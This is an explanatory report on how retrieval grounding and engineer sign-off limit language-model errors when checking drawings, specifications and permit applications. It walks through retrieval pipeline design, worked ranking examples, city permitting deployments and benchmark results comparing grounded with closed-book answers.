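# Retrieval grounding and engineer sign-off as limits on AI errors in engineering document review

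## What engineering document review is and where language models enter it

Engineering document review means checking drawings, calculations, specifications and product data against the applicable requirements before anyone buys or builds from them. Engineers or contractors submit these documents, called deliverables, for acceptance. Engineering firms, public works departments and permit offices now do part of the checking with large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. These organisations rely on two safeguards to keep the models' errors out of the finished structure. Grounding makes the model answer from supplied source text, such as the clauses of a standard, instead of from what it learned in training. In sign-off, a named, qualified person records their approval of a document or review and takes responsibility for it.

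### Who checks what

The designer checks first, comparing dimensions, loads and notes with the client's brief and the codes before releasing anything. If an error would be serious, an engineer who had no part in the design then checks it again. This independent check helps because the second engineer does not share the designer's assumptions. For a major bridge or a deep excavation, that engineer may come from another firm and recalculate the structure from scratch.

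As construction approaches, the contractor proposes a particular pump, door or concrete mix and sends the owner's consultant a submittal, a package of evidence that the product or method meets the project specification. The consultant compares the submittal with the contract documents before the contractor orders or installs anything.

A permit office checks designs against the law on the public's behalf, whatever the owner and contractor have agreed. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes two stages. In intake screening, staff check that an application includes all the necessary documents and that each is complete. In plan review, several teams check whether the design complies with the land use and building codes. The median application for a small residential building in Seattle goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening and 3.7 rounds of plan review,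 at about a month per round. Much of the interest in automated checking comes from the hope of removing one or two of those rounds.

### The layers of requirements

These reviewers do not all work from the same rules. Requirements come in layers, and an item can satisfy most of them and still be wrong. A hypothetical example is the steel pipe supports in the wet well of a seaside pumping station.

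| Layer | Who sets it | What it requires of the supports |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Makes compliance with the building code a condition of the permit |
| Adopted code | The state or city, which picks an edition and amends it | Bracing against earthquakes |
| Referenced standard | A standards body; it binds because a code or contract cites it | A minimum zinc thickness on galvanized steel |
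| General specification | The owner, for all its projects | Hot-dip galvanized steel |
| Project specification | The owner's consultant, for this job | Grade 316 stainless steel inside the wet well |

The contractor submits a properly braced galvanized support, with a certificate showing that the zinc coating is thick enough. The support meets the code, the standard and the general specification. But the contract in this example has an order-of-precedence clause that ranks the project specification, which requires stainless steel, above the general one. The support therefore fails the governing requirement, which is the clause that applies once the reviewer has settled editions, amendments, exceptions and precedence. The building code doesn't rule out galvanized steel here, so a permit officer would have no reason to object, and the consultant's submittal review is the only check likely to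 stop the support.

A contract can usually demand more than the code, but it cannot excuse anyone from the code. The code can also vary by location, so two identical houses on either side of a city boundary may be subject to different rules. UpCodes (2026), a company that sells software for code research, says its library includes local amendments from more than 6,000 jurisdictions.

### Hallucination and the two kinds of review error

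A language model can produce a clause number, a dimension or an exception that appears in no standard, worded as confidently as a correct one. This is usually called hallucination, meaning output that reads well but has no basis in fact or in the source. Models also make plainer mistakes, such as leaving out a condition or confusing two editions. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 widely used models on questions about Hong Kong's fire codes, written with domain experts. Proprietary models could reach 80 to 90 percent on multiple-choice questions, while human raters put the accuracy of answers to open-ended questions at 50 to 70 percent. The open-ended result is more relevant to document review, because reviewers don't choose from a list of possible answers.

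Whatever its cause, an error affects the building only through the verdict it produces. It can lead to a false alarm, where the check reports a compliant item as a breach, or a missed non-compliance, where the check passes a real breach or never examines it.

The words "never examines" belong in that definition. In Seattle's trial of CivCheck, a tool that screens permit applications, 35 of the 90 reasons staff had logged for rejecting applications at intake concerned checks that the trial had not set up, so an applicant who saw a clean result would have had no warning of those 35.

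In its report, the City of Seattle counts a pass as the "positive" result, so a "false positive" is a missed correction and a "false negative" is an unnecessary flag. In error detection, these terms usually have the opposite meanings.

The two errors have very different consequences. Someone who sees a false alarm can check it and dismiss it. In the Seattle trial, the tool raised four false alarms by flagging topographic surveys as missing. The normal rule required the surveys, but staff had used their discretion to waive them. One of the four sites had steep slopes, which ordinarily call for a survey, but the work was entirely within an existing basement, and intake staff had confirmed with the geotechnical team that the slopes did not matter. An engineer might spend a few minutes reading such a flag, while an applicant who takes it at face value may pay for an unnecessary survey.

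A missed non-compliance gives the reviewer no such prompt, because the reviewer sees a pass or nothing at all. If no later check catches the breach, the contractor builds it. Correcting it then means removing finished work, and the fault may do harm before anyone finds it. An engineer therefore learns little from a single accuracy figure. Two tools may each be right 95 times in 100, but one raises five needless queries while the other passes five breaches.

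Hallucination can cause a model to fail a compliant item or pass a breach. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) describes a system at Meta that turns legal statutes into specifications for software teams, and highlights two dangers, an invented obligation and a missed exemption. In a building check, either error would make a compliant item look like a breach. The opposite errors, an invented exemption and a missed obligation, are more serious because they let a breach pass.

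### One check from start to finish

Every check of this kind, whoever or whatever carries it out, has four steps. The pipe support can serve again.

1. **Find the requirement.** The reviewer needs the stainless steel clause in the project specification, and needs to know that it overrides the galvanized steel clause in the general one.
2. **Find the evidence in the deliverable.** The material appears on the contractor's data sheet, perhaps in a table that covers six product variants. The location of the support appears somewhere else, on a drawing.
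3. **Compare.** Galvanized steel is not grade 316 stainless steel. Many comparisons are harder than this, with units to convert or a condition that has to hold before the limit applies.
4. **Give a verdict.** The answer is pass, fail or query, where a query means that the documents do not settle the matter and a person has to ask.

Grounding helps with the first step by giving the model the text of the requirement. It also helps with the third, because the model can compare the evidence with that text instead of reconstructing the clause from memory. It does little for the second step, because a perfect copy of the specification does not stop anyone from reading the wrong row of a data sheet. Grounding alone also does not guarantee that the model has the right clause. A model that receives only the general specification can quote it word for word, cite it correctly and still pass the galvanized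 support.

The engineer signs off after the fourth step. They see a verdict, ideally with the clause and the evidence beside it, and accept or change it. They can correct an error from any earlier step, but whether they catch it depends on how much of the earlier work they repeat. An engineer who reads only the quoted clause and the verdict will probably approve the support, because the two agree.

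The permit office in Bellevue, Washington, uses both safeguards in its routine work. Its assistant drafts answers to pre-application questions, citing sources such as the city code, zoning regulations and parcel records, and staff then review, edit and finalise the drafts (City of Bellevue, 2026). Meta's system also shows experts its suggestion alongside the source text and leaves final approval to them.

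Products differ in how many of the four steps they give to a model. UpCodes markets a feature that analyses drawings and links each issue it reports to a drawing page and a code section, so that a person can retrace the first two steps. The version of CivCheck that Seattle tested used AI to extract content from the plans as structured data, then applied fixed rules to that data. Because the rules make the comparison, a model can't hallucinate at that step, though the extraction can still go wrong.

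### Bounds by construction and bounds on the odds

The fixed rules in CivCheck illustrate a distinction that matters for both safeguards. Some limits on error hold by construction, which means the system's design makes a certain kind of error impossible, however badly the model performs. For example, a program could look up every clause number a model cites and block any finding whose clause is not in the stored standard. Engineers would then never see a citation to a clause missing from the stored copy, but a cited clause could still be irrelevant to the item.

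Other limits only make errors less likely. One is an instruction to answer from the supplied text, which the model usually follows but sometimes does not. Another is human review. An organisation has to measure how much such limits reduce error, and the result can change when it switches models or when the reviewers get busier.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a method for checking data for the European Train Control System, a signalling standard. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a logical formula holds, evaluates every formal rule. The language model plays no part in that evaluation, but it may help to write the rules and the material around them, and a human reviewer must examine everything it writes. Reviewers look for faults such as a loop that runs one step too many or too few. A solver would apply such a faulty rule correctly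 and still return a wrong result, so its guarantee depends on the earlier human review. The paper leaves its counts of accepted and rejected items to a follow-up, so the quality of that review can't yet be quantified.

Sign-off lowers the odds of error, but the reduction can be small. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is little more than formal approval, from substantive review, in which a person questions the evidence and the reasoning. Its literature survey found repeated warnings that reviewers slip from substantive to ceremonial review when they have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough. Language models reliably produce fluent text, even when it is wrong.

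*Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a preprint on governance, concludes that reliance on human review is misplaced unless someone states review capacity as a number and compares it with the volume of output to be reviewed. For example, if a tool issues 400 verdicts a day and one engineer spends eight hours reviewing them, each verdict gets 72 seconds. That may be enough time to confirm a door width, but it is not enough to find a precedence clause in a contract.

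### Who uses such tools in 2026

Permit offices are the most visible users, and most of them use the tool before the official review. Honolulu has gone furthest by requiring applicants for most small residential projects to run their plans through CivCheck first. Since 1 September 2026, the city has rejected applications that skip this step (Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting, *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*, 2026). Plans that complete the check receive a watermark, but the check does not replace the department's own review or guarantee a permit.

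The early results from Honolulu are about speed, and officials there disagree about what they mean. In Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (2026), the department's director reported 58 percent fewer review cycles and 67 percent fewer corrections. A council member pointed out that applications had risen by 34 percent and permits issued by only 5 percent, which would imply a growing backlog. The department replied that its count of 9,252 permits includes many dormant ones.

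The fall in corrections is the figure most relevant to errors, but it has several possible explanations. Applicants may be submitting cleaner plans, more careful applicants may have chosen the tool while it was still optional, or reviewers may be checking plans with the watermark less closely. Only an independent check of approved plans could distinguish between these explanations.

In March 2026, Denver's council approved a five-year contract for the same product, worth about $4.6 million (Sequeira, *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*). City staff began implementing it in April, and CBS Colorado covered the public launch in autumn 2026 (*Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology*). Reports of the share of applications that succeed at the first attempt range from 30 to 38 percent, and the city's goal is 80 percent. An official told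 Colorado Politics that staff keep the final review (*Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*). Sequeira lists Los Angeles among the large cities that have recently launched AI tools for housing permits. Toronto opened a voluntary pre-check for residential buildings of up to two units on 27 August 2026, and the City of Toronto (2026) promises a complete staff review whether or not an applicant uses it.

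Seattle has been more cautious. After its trial, the city recommended a larger pilot that would check only whether applications are complete, partly because many code requirements do not translate into unambiguous machine logic.

The federal government is also funding automated permitting. The *Automated Permitting Systems Demonstration NOFO*, a funding notice from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, offers about $3 million for an expected six awards to governments that deploy automated permitting and help evaluate it. Its core metrics are permit timelines, revision cycles and review outcomes. A federal housing law enacted in the summer of 2026 adds a fund of $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting, with or without AI.

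Private firms use similar tools earlier in a project. UpCodes introduced its drawing analysis in June 2026 for design teams that want to find problems before they apply for a permit. *Trust but verify* (Thibault, 2026) reports that the Californian builder Novo Construction uses AI to compare packages of drawings. Public clients have also begun to set requirements for AI. The Hong Kong Development Bureau's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026) does so for the larger consultancies in its public works programme.

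A check inside a firm is followed by fewer safeguards than a permit pre-check. A city reviewer still goes through the plans if Honolulu's tool misses a building code violation, but if a consultant's tool wrongly accepts the galvanized pipe support, the next person to deal with it may be the installer.

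## How retrieval ties a model's answer to the text of a standard

Whether a consultant's tool accepts the galvanized pipe support depends first on which clauses the model receives. These are usually supplied through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks passages from a document collection and adds them to the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) covers 128 highly cited studies of the method, which Meta AI introduced in 2020. Retrieval does not remove what the model learned in training, so an answer can still draw on a superseded edition that was in the training data.

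Engineering standards need more elaborate retrieval, because the meaning of a clause often depends on its heading, a table or another clause. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US national standard for road signs, signals and markings. The system does not review drawings, but a review tool has to find clauses in much the same way.

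### Parsing the standard

A parser takes the published file, usually a PDF, and produces text, tables and figures that a program can search. Tables and formulas are the hardest to extract correctly. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a test collection from South Korean fire-safety law and found that about 2 percent of the provisions had complex tables or formulas stored as images. They had a language model transcribe the images, then corrected the results by hand. Even this small share matters because codes tend to put their numerical limits in tables and formulas, and no later step can retrieve a limit that the parser dropped.

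GEMS-RAG finds each caption on a page and takes the region between it and the next caption as the figure or table. It then compares every figure and table number in the text with the items it extracted and, before it finishes loading the document, flags any that are missing. This check catches a lost table, but it would not catch a misread digit, such as a 7 that the parser had read as a 1.

The parser also determines which edition of the standard the tool uses. Chae and colleagues loaded the law as it stood on 30 April 2025, because a 2022 reform had split the old fire code in two and commercial search engines still tended to rank the outdated pages first. If a firm loads the wrong edition or leaves out the local amendments, the tool will accurately quote the wrong text.

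### Cutting the text into chunks

The next step divides the parsed text into chunks, the units the search compares and returns. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) used 150-word chunks with a 15-word overlap between neighbours, so that fewer sentences would lose their context at a cut. It also tested recursive chunking, which splits the text at natural breaks such as paragraphs and keeps subdividing until each piece is short enough, and a method that groups sentences with similar meanings.

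Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose the pumping station's specification requires stainless steel supports in the wet well, and a later sentence allows galvanized steel for temporary ones. If the search returns only the chunk with the rule, the model may wrongly reject a galvanized temporary support, and if it returns only the exception, the model may wrongly accept a galvanized permanent one.

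Standards come with numbered divisions, and splitting the text along them for retrieval seems to work well. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared ways of splitting the German Civil Code. Chunks that matched its sections and subsections retrieved the right section most often, ahead of more elaborate methods that overrode the structure. *Generative knowledge-guided review system for construction disclosure documents* (Xiao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 21.5 percent gain in a ranking measure from a system that groups construction text by meaning. The two findings are compatible because Xiao and colleagues worked with unstructured collections, which have fewer clause boundaries to follow, and their figure also reflects a new retrieval method.

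The system in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) splits the Chinese concrete and steel codes at their headings, then splits any section longer than 400 characters at line breaks. It labels each chunk with the types of structure it applies to, so a search can skip chunks that don't apply. If no chunks pass this filter, the system searches all of them, which avoids an empty result but can return a clause meant for another type of structure.

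GEMS-RAG splits the manual into one chunk per paragraph and labels each chunk with its part, chapter, section and rule type. The manual has four rule types. A Standard is mandatory and typically uses "shall", Guidance recommends with "should", an Option permits with "may", and Support only informs. Without the label, a paragraph separated from its heading could leave a reviewer unable to tell whether departing from it is a breach. The manual's 678 sections became 5,705 chunks, or about eight per section, so a rule and its exception will often be in separate chunks, connected by their shared section label.

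### Two ways to search

Dense search compares meanings. An embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector, processes every chunk in advance and each question as it arrives. The system then ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_q,\mathbf{e}_i)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_q\cdot\mathbf{e}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert}$$

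Here $\mathbf{e}_q$ is the question's vector and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector of chunk $i$. The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Dense search can match "handrail" with "guard" even though the words differ.

Dense search is much weaker on numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, for example a 20 percent stake and a 5 percent stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test used financial sentences and asked about size, so it is only indirect evidence about engineering designations,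 but it gives good reason to doubt that dense search will reliably separate IP54 from IP65. These ratings describe how well an enclosure keeps out dust and water, with IP54 covering splashes and IP65 covering jets.

Keyword search looks for the exact words in a query. The standard formula, BM25, scores a chunk higher for each query word it contains and gives rare words more weight. GEMS-RAG uses a learned variant, in which a model sets the weight of each word. Keyword search handles "IP65" well, but it misses a clause that expresses the same requirement in other words.

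In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add BM25 keyword search to a system that searches page images, to handle questions that depend on an exact term. A small language model first extracts the technical terms and identifiers from the question, and BM25 then searches for them. If the small model leaves out the designation, BM25 won't search for it.

### Merging the rankings: a worked example

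Most systems that run both searches need a way to combine the results. The raw scores are on different scales, so GEMS-RAG uses reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and adds up a value based on each chunk's position in the two lists:

$$S_{\text{RRF}}(q,c_i)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{\kappa+\text{rank}_r(c_i)}$$

The sum runs over the lists $r$, here the dense and keyword lists. The constant $\kappa$ reduces the advantage of ranking first and is commonly set to 60.

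This example uses an invented specification with four clauses and the query "test certificate for IP65 panel". Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The query's vector is (4, 4, 7). It and the four clause vectors below all have length 9.

| Clause | Vector | Cosine | Dense rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Test IP54 panel enclosures with splashed water | (3, 6, 6) | 0.963 | 1 | 3 | 0.03227 |
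| B. Test IP65 enclosures with a water jet and supply a certificate | (1, 4, 8) | 0.938 | 2 | 1 | 0.03252 |
| C. Supply a signed test certificate for each panel | (4, 7, 4) | 0.889 | 3 | 2 | 0.03200 |
| D. Engrave panel labels in English | (6, 6, 3) | 0.852 | 4 | 4 | 0.03125 |

For clause A, the cosine is (4×3 + 4×6 + 7×6) / (9×9) = 78/81, or 0.963. Dense search therefore ranks clause A, the IP54 clause, first. Keyword search ranks clause B first because no other clause contains the rare term "IP65". Clause B's fused score is 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252, and clause A's is 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227, so the combined ranking puts clause B, the correct clause, first.

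Clause B wins only narrowly. If clause A had come second in the keyword list, the two would have tied, because the method gives an exact match on a rare term no more credit than any other first place. GEMS-RAG's settings also favour dense search, weighting it 1.00 against 0.60 for keyword search. If those weights multiply the two terms, clause B still wins here, by 0.02597 to 0.02592.

Fusion can also make results worse. In the Korean test, which used real questions sent to the fire agency, Chae and colleagues measured the share of relevant provisions that appeared in the top 20 results. Keyword search alone found 30 percent, the better of two embedding models found 62 percent, and merging the two lists found 60 percent. People who write to a fire agency rarely use the statute's wording, but an engineer who types a designation from a data sheet is more likely to, so a firm should test fusion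 on its own queries before relying on it.

### Following cross-references

The governing requirement sometimes looks nothing like the question. One person in the Korean collection asked whether the open-air corridor on a floor of 1,015 square metres counted towards the floor's area. The area matters because the law treats a floor as "windowless", which brings extra fire equipment, if its qualifying openings add up to no more than one thirtieth of its area, or about 34 square metres here. Search readily finds this definition, but the definition refers to a building decree for the method of measurement, and the decree measures to the centrelines of walls and columns. A model that receives only the fire-safety definition has a real and relevant clause but lacks the rule that settles the question.

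To find such provisions, a system can store the references between clauses as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Chae and colleagues start from the passages that dense search ranks highest and raise the scores of provisions linked to them, with a discount for general articles that many others cite. This raised the share of relevant provisions that appeared in the top 20 from 61.7 to 62.9 percent with the stronger embedding model and from 57.7 to 62.3 percent with the weaker one, though more than a third were still missing in both cases.

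The GEMS-RAG graph has 8,240 points, which represent parts, chapters, sections, paragraphs, figures, tables and traffic devices, and 18,245 links. If a question names a section, figure, table or device, each candidate paragraph gets a score of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of links between the paragraph and the named item. A paragraph that cites the named table directly scores one half. If the parser misses a reference, the graph lacks that link. A reference to another standard can be followed only if someone has loaded that standard too.

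### Extra weight for mandatory text

Azad and colleagues combine these signals into a first-stage score:

$$S=\lambda_1 S_{\text{RRF}}+\lambda_2 S_{\text{graph}}+\lambda_3\,(w-1)+\lambda_4 s_{\text{hier}}$$

The $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts, and $s_{\text{hier}}$ is higher for paragraphs from a part, chapter or section that the question names. The rule-type weight $w$ is 1.20 for a Standard, 1.00 for Guidance, 0.90 for an Option and 0.70 for Support. These weights are meant to rank mandatory text above advice when both are about equally relevant.

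Unless the program rescales the terms, a paragraph's rule type may count for more than its position in both searches combined. With $\lambda_3$ at 0.30, a Standard gains 0.06 and an Option loses 0.03, a gap of 0.09. Azad and colleagues do not state $\kappa$, but if it is 60, reciprocal rank fusion can add no more than about 0.03 in total. This weighting could matter in compliance work, because an Option may contain the permission that makes an item acceptable.

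### Reranking

A reranker then limits the damage by scoring the candidates afresh. GEMS-RAG takes 30 chunks from each search, keeps 30 after fusion and expands the list to 40 through the graph. A cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and one passage together, then scores each candidate on its text. This is slower than comparing stored vectors, so it comes last. GEMS-RAG passes on the six highest-scoring paragraphs. In tests by Azad and colleagues, removing the reranker hurt results more than removing any other part they tested.

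The rule-type weight therefore affects which paragraphs reach the reranker, but the reranker alone decides which of them reach the model. If it ranks a governing clause seventh, the model doesn't receive that clause. Nothing in the model's input shows that the clause exists, and an engineer who sees only the finished answer has no sign of it either.

### Writing the prompt and the answer

The prompt contains the question, the six paragraphs with their section numbers and rule types, and three worked examples of good answers. GEMS-RAG includes at most 1,400 characters from each paragraph, so the model works from no more than 8,400 characters of retrieved text, out of a manual of more than 1,100 pages. If a longer paragraph ends with an exception, the prompt leaves out the exception.

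A separate rule determines whether images are included. It includes them when a question names a figure or uses a word such as "show", and omits them when a question asks about a definition or a permission and has no visual cue. This saves space and keeps out irrelevant drawings, but a question about whether something is allowed may reach the model without the drawing that answers it.

The model then writes an answer and cites sections, figures or tables. Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied passages support the answer, and completeness is the degree to which the answer includes every condition, exception and quantity that the standard attaches to the matter. An answer can be faithful to the supplied passages and still be incomplete if a condition appears in a passage that was not supplied.

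A citation also doesn't prove that the clause shaped the verdict. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, a failed check on structural detailing triggers the search for a clause. The program then adds the code number, clause number and an excerpt to the record of the violation. Because the program copies these from storage, a model cannot invent them. But the check fails before the search begins, so the clause documents the finding rather than producing it. An engineer reading the report still has to check whether the attached clause is the one the design breached.

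### Checking the citations

After the model answers, GEMS-RAG looks up every cited section, figure and table in its graph and rejects any citation without an exact match. Designers must still decide what to do with a sentence that carried a rejected citation, because deleting the citation and keeping the claim would leave the reader worse off.

The lookup covers the whole manual, not just the six paragraphs in the prompt, so a model could cite a real section that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt, and the citation would pass. A stricter program could accept only sections that were in the prompt. It could also require a quotation and compare it with the stored text character by character, which would expose any altered numbers in the quotation. An exact comparison cannot establish whether the quoted words support the conclusion, because that is a matter of interpretation.

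Raters in Qiu and colleagues' Hong Kong fire-code benchmark scored these failures separately. An answer that cites a real but irrelevant clause gets 80 percent, one that omits critical information gets 60, one with fabricated content gets 30, and one that fundamentally misunderstands the regulation gets zero. The benchmark did not test retrieval, but a lookup could detect only some fabrication and none of the other three failures. The mild penalty for an irrelevant clause suits an examination better than a compliance check, where the wrong clause can reverse the verdict.

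### Declining to answer

Unless the designer sets a minimum score, retrieval returns a fixed number of passages even if none is relevant. The model therefore needs a way to decline to answer. In a document check, it does this by giving the verdict "query", which sends the matter to a person.

Azad and colleagues' 150 test questions included 30 that the standard does not answer, such as how many licensed traffic engineers an agency must employ per 100 miles of road. Their selected model, Claude Fable 5, handled nearly all of these 30 correctly.

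A model has a harder time declining to answer when the standard contains the answer but the search has missed part of it. Chae and colleagues tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each of which needed two linked provisions. They supplied only one, added the option "cannot be determined" and told the models to choose it if the evidence was insufficient. Four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, chose it 43 to 54 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose it 72 percent of the time. When given both provisions, all five models answered 79 to 86 percent of the questions correctly.

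Further training on legal text improved two of the models' answers when they had both provisions, but made them less likely to decline to answer when one was missing. Specialised training may therefore make a tool sound more expert when its evidence is incomplete. Claude Fable 5's better result doesn't show whether newer models have overcome this, because a question about staffing levels is plainly outside the scope of a traffic-sign manual, whereas half of a cross-reference looks like a usable answer.

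The same experiment is relevant to a common safeguard, which is to instruct the model to answer only from the supplied sources. The models had clear instructions and an explicit option to decline, yet they often chose an answer that the text could not support. Such an instruction is still worth including because it takes almost no effort to add.

### Putting the whole document in the prompt

A tool can skip retrieval by giving the model the entire standard. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, DesignQA, compared the two approaches on the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a student racing-car competition. The whole rulebook took about 70,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Retrieval supplied at most 15 chunks of 250 tokens, about a twentieth of the rulebook. Models did better with the full text, though it could cost up to 25 times as much.

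Putting the full text in the prompt means no ranking step can drop a clause, and each rule stays with its exceptions. The model may still overlook or misread those exceptions, and the parser may have lost a table. The volume of text also limits this method, because a real project can involve dozens of referenced standards besides the code and the specifications.

A firm can also combine the approaches by placing the short project specification in the prompt in full, since it contains the contract's special demands, and searching the longer standards. Another option is to start from the requirements and search the deliverable. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) checks company policies this way, turning each requirement into a question and searching the submitted documents for evidence. This ensures that the tool at least searches for evidence on every listed requirement, whereas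 a search that starts from the deliverable can miss a requirement for something the designer left out.

### What each constraint guarantees

| Constraint | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a fixed edition | The search draws only on the loaded text | Whether that edition and its amendments apply to the project |
| Comparing figure and table references with the extracted items | The system finds or flags every figure and table that its parser sees mentioned | Whether the contents are correct |
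| Chunks that follow paragraphs and carry labels | Each passage keeps its recorded section number and rule type | Whether its exceptions arrive with it |
| Keyword search beside dense search | The search takes exact designations into account | Whether the right clause ranks high enough |
| A graph of cross-references | The system can follow any link it has recorded | References that the parser missed and standards that nobody loaded |
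| Extra weight for mandatory text | Mandatory paragraphs get a higher first-stage score | Whether permissions and exceptions also reach the model |
| The whole document in the prompt | No search step drops a clause from that document | Whether the model uses the right clause, and what other documents require |
| An instruction to use only the sources | Nothing, though it improves the odds | Whether the model follows it |
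| An option to decline | The model has a permitted alternative to guessing | Whether the model takes it |
| Looking up each citation | The cited clause exists in the stored standard | Whether the clause governs, whether the model read it correctly, and whether another clause also applies |

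## How much grounding reduces errors, and which errors remain

Grounding removes most of the errors a language model makes when it answers from memory, at least on simple questions about a document someone has already chosen. Many of the remaining errors are omissions. A grounded answer usually reflects the supplied text accurately but may leave out an exception or another requirement that applies. Models do much worse when they have to list every relevant rule, which is closer to what document review involves.

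### Inspection questions with and without the documents

Samsami and Sayed (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, tested three models on 70 questions that a highway construction inspector might ask. They wrote ten questions for each of seven public documents, including a set of bridge-project drawings, an asphalt specification, several safety guides and a 247-page manual of testing procedures. They chose Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small or mid-tier models, because an agency could afford to use them widely.

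Each model answered the questions under three conditions. In the closed-book condition it received only the question. In the retrieval condition it also received the five passages, of up to 700 characters each, that dense search ranked closest to the question. In the full-document condition it received the whole source document. Since the same models answered the same questions, the differences between conditions come from the documents.

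Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy ($A$), relevance ($R$), clarity ($C$) and terminology ($T$). A weighted sum gave the overall score:

$$\text{Score}=0.5A+0.25R+0.15C+0.10T$$

To check the grading, a licensed engineer rated 75 of the answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them. The engineer's and the grading model's scores were within one point of each other for 83 percent of these answers, and the grading model was stricter by 0.41 points on average.

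Samsami and Sayed count an answer as factually unacceptable if its accuracy grade is 1 or 2. Without documents, 56 to 64 percent of answers were unacceptable, depending on the model. With retrieval, the share fell to 7 percent for Claude (about 5 of 70 answers), 10 percent for GPT (about 7) and 19 percent for Gemini (about 13). Retrieval therefore cut the number of unacceptable answers by somewhere between two thirds and nine tenths.

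One question was about the diameter of the tie-off cable, to which workers attach their fall protection. The bridge drawings specify 3/8 inch. Without the drawings, Claude answered 5/8 inch and attributed the figure to national safety standards. GPT gave a range of 5/16 to 3/8 inch, and Gemini answered that there is no single standard diameter. With the retrieved passages, all three gave 3/8 inch. The figure comes from one bridge project in Connecticut, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

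The closed-book figures overstate the danger somewhat, because they count refusals as unacceptable. When Samsami and Sayed asked for the name of the engineer on the second drawing, all three models replied that they did not have it. A refusal like that wastes a little of an inspector's time, whereas a false cable diameter could lead to an unsafe installation. Samsami and Sayed write that the models rarely declined in the closed-book condition, but give no count, and five of the nine closed-book answers they print as examples are refusals.

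The same question also produced an error with retrieval. Claude and GPT gave the correct name, Lochner, but Gemini replied that the information did not list the engineer for the second drawing. Samsami and Sayed attribute this to the search ranking the right text too low. But they describe a search that does not depend on the model, so all three models should have received the same five passages. It seems more likely that Gemini received the name and failed to connect it with the second drawing.

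Average scores with retrieval differed by only 0.22 points between models, and Samsami and Sayed conclude that agencies can choose between the major vendors on cost, data terms and ease of integration. That conclusion calls for more caution, because Gemini produced nearly three times as many unacceptable answers as Claude, and the rate of bad answers matters more than average quality in a compliance check.

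### What changes from one document to another

The benefit of grounding varied widely. The table gives the average overall score of the three models for each document.

| Document | No document | Retrieval | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall protection drawings for one bridge project | 1.70 | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| State manual of testing procedures, 247 pages | 1.83 | 3.25 | Not tested |
| Federal guide to traffic sign sheeting | 2.30 | 4.43 | 4.38 |
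| Federal guide to scaffolds | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.94 |
| Asphalt specification for one project | 2.80 | 4.29 | 4.37 |
| Federal construction safety digest | 3.49 | 4.04 | 4.32 |
| Federal fall protection quiz | 3.82 | 4.61 | 4.71 |

Retrieval generally helped most where the models had scored lowest without documents. The correlation between the closed-book score and the gain from retrieval was −0.83, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The models knew something about widely published federal safety rules but almost nothing about the contents of one project's drawings. This is encouraging for document review, because project documents often contain the requirements that are easiest to overlook.

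Retrieval did worst on the 247-page manual. Samsami and Sayed suggest that its dense cross-references make the right passages hard to find. Its length may also matter, because five passages totaled about 900 tokens, roughly 3 percent of the average length of the other documents but only half a percent of this manual. At about 175,000 tokens, the manual was too long to give to the models in full. Without a whole-document score for comparison, it is unclear whether the search or the difficulty of the procedures caused the low result.

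The manual's score of 3.25 is also worse than it looks, because the scoring formula gives 3.0 even to an answer with the lowest grade for accuracy and the highest grades for everything else.

For the documents that fitted, supplying the full text instead of five passages raised the average score by 0.11 to 0.17 points, but the increase was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Using the full text also took about 35 times as much input. On this evidence, a firm loses little accuracy by using retrieval for short documents and direct questions.

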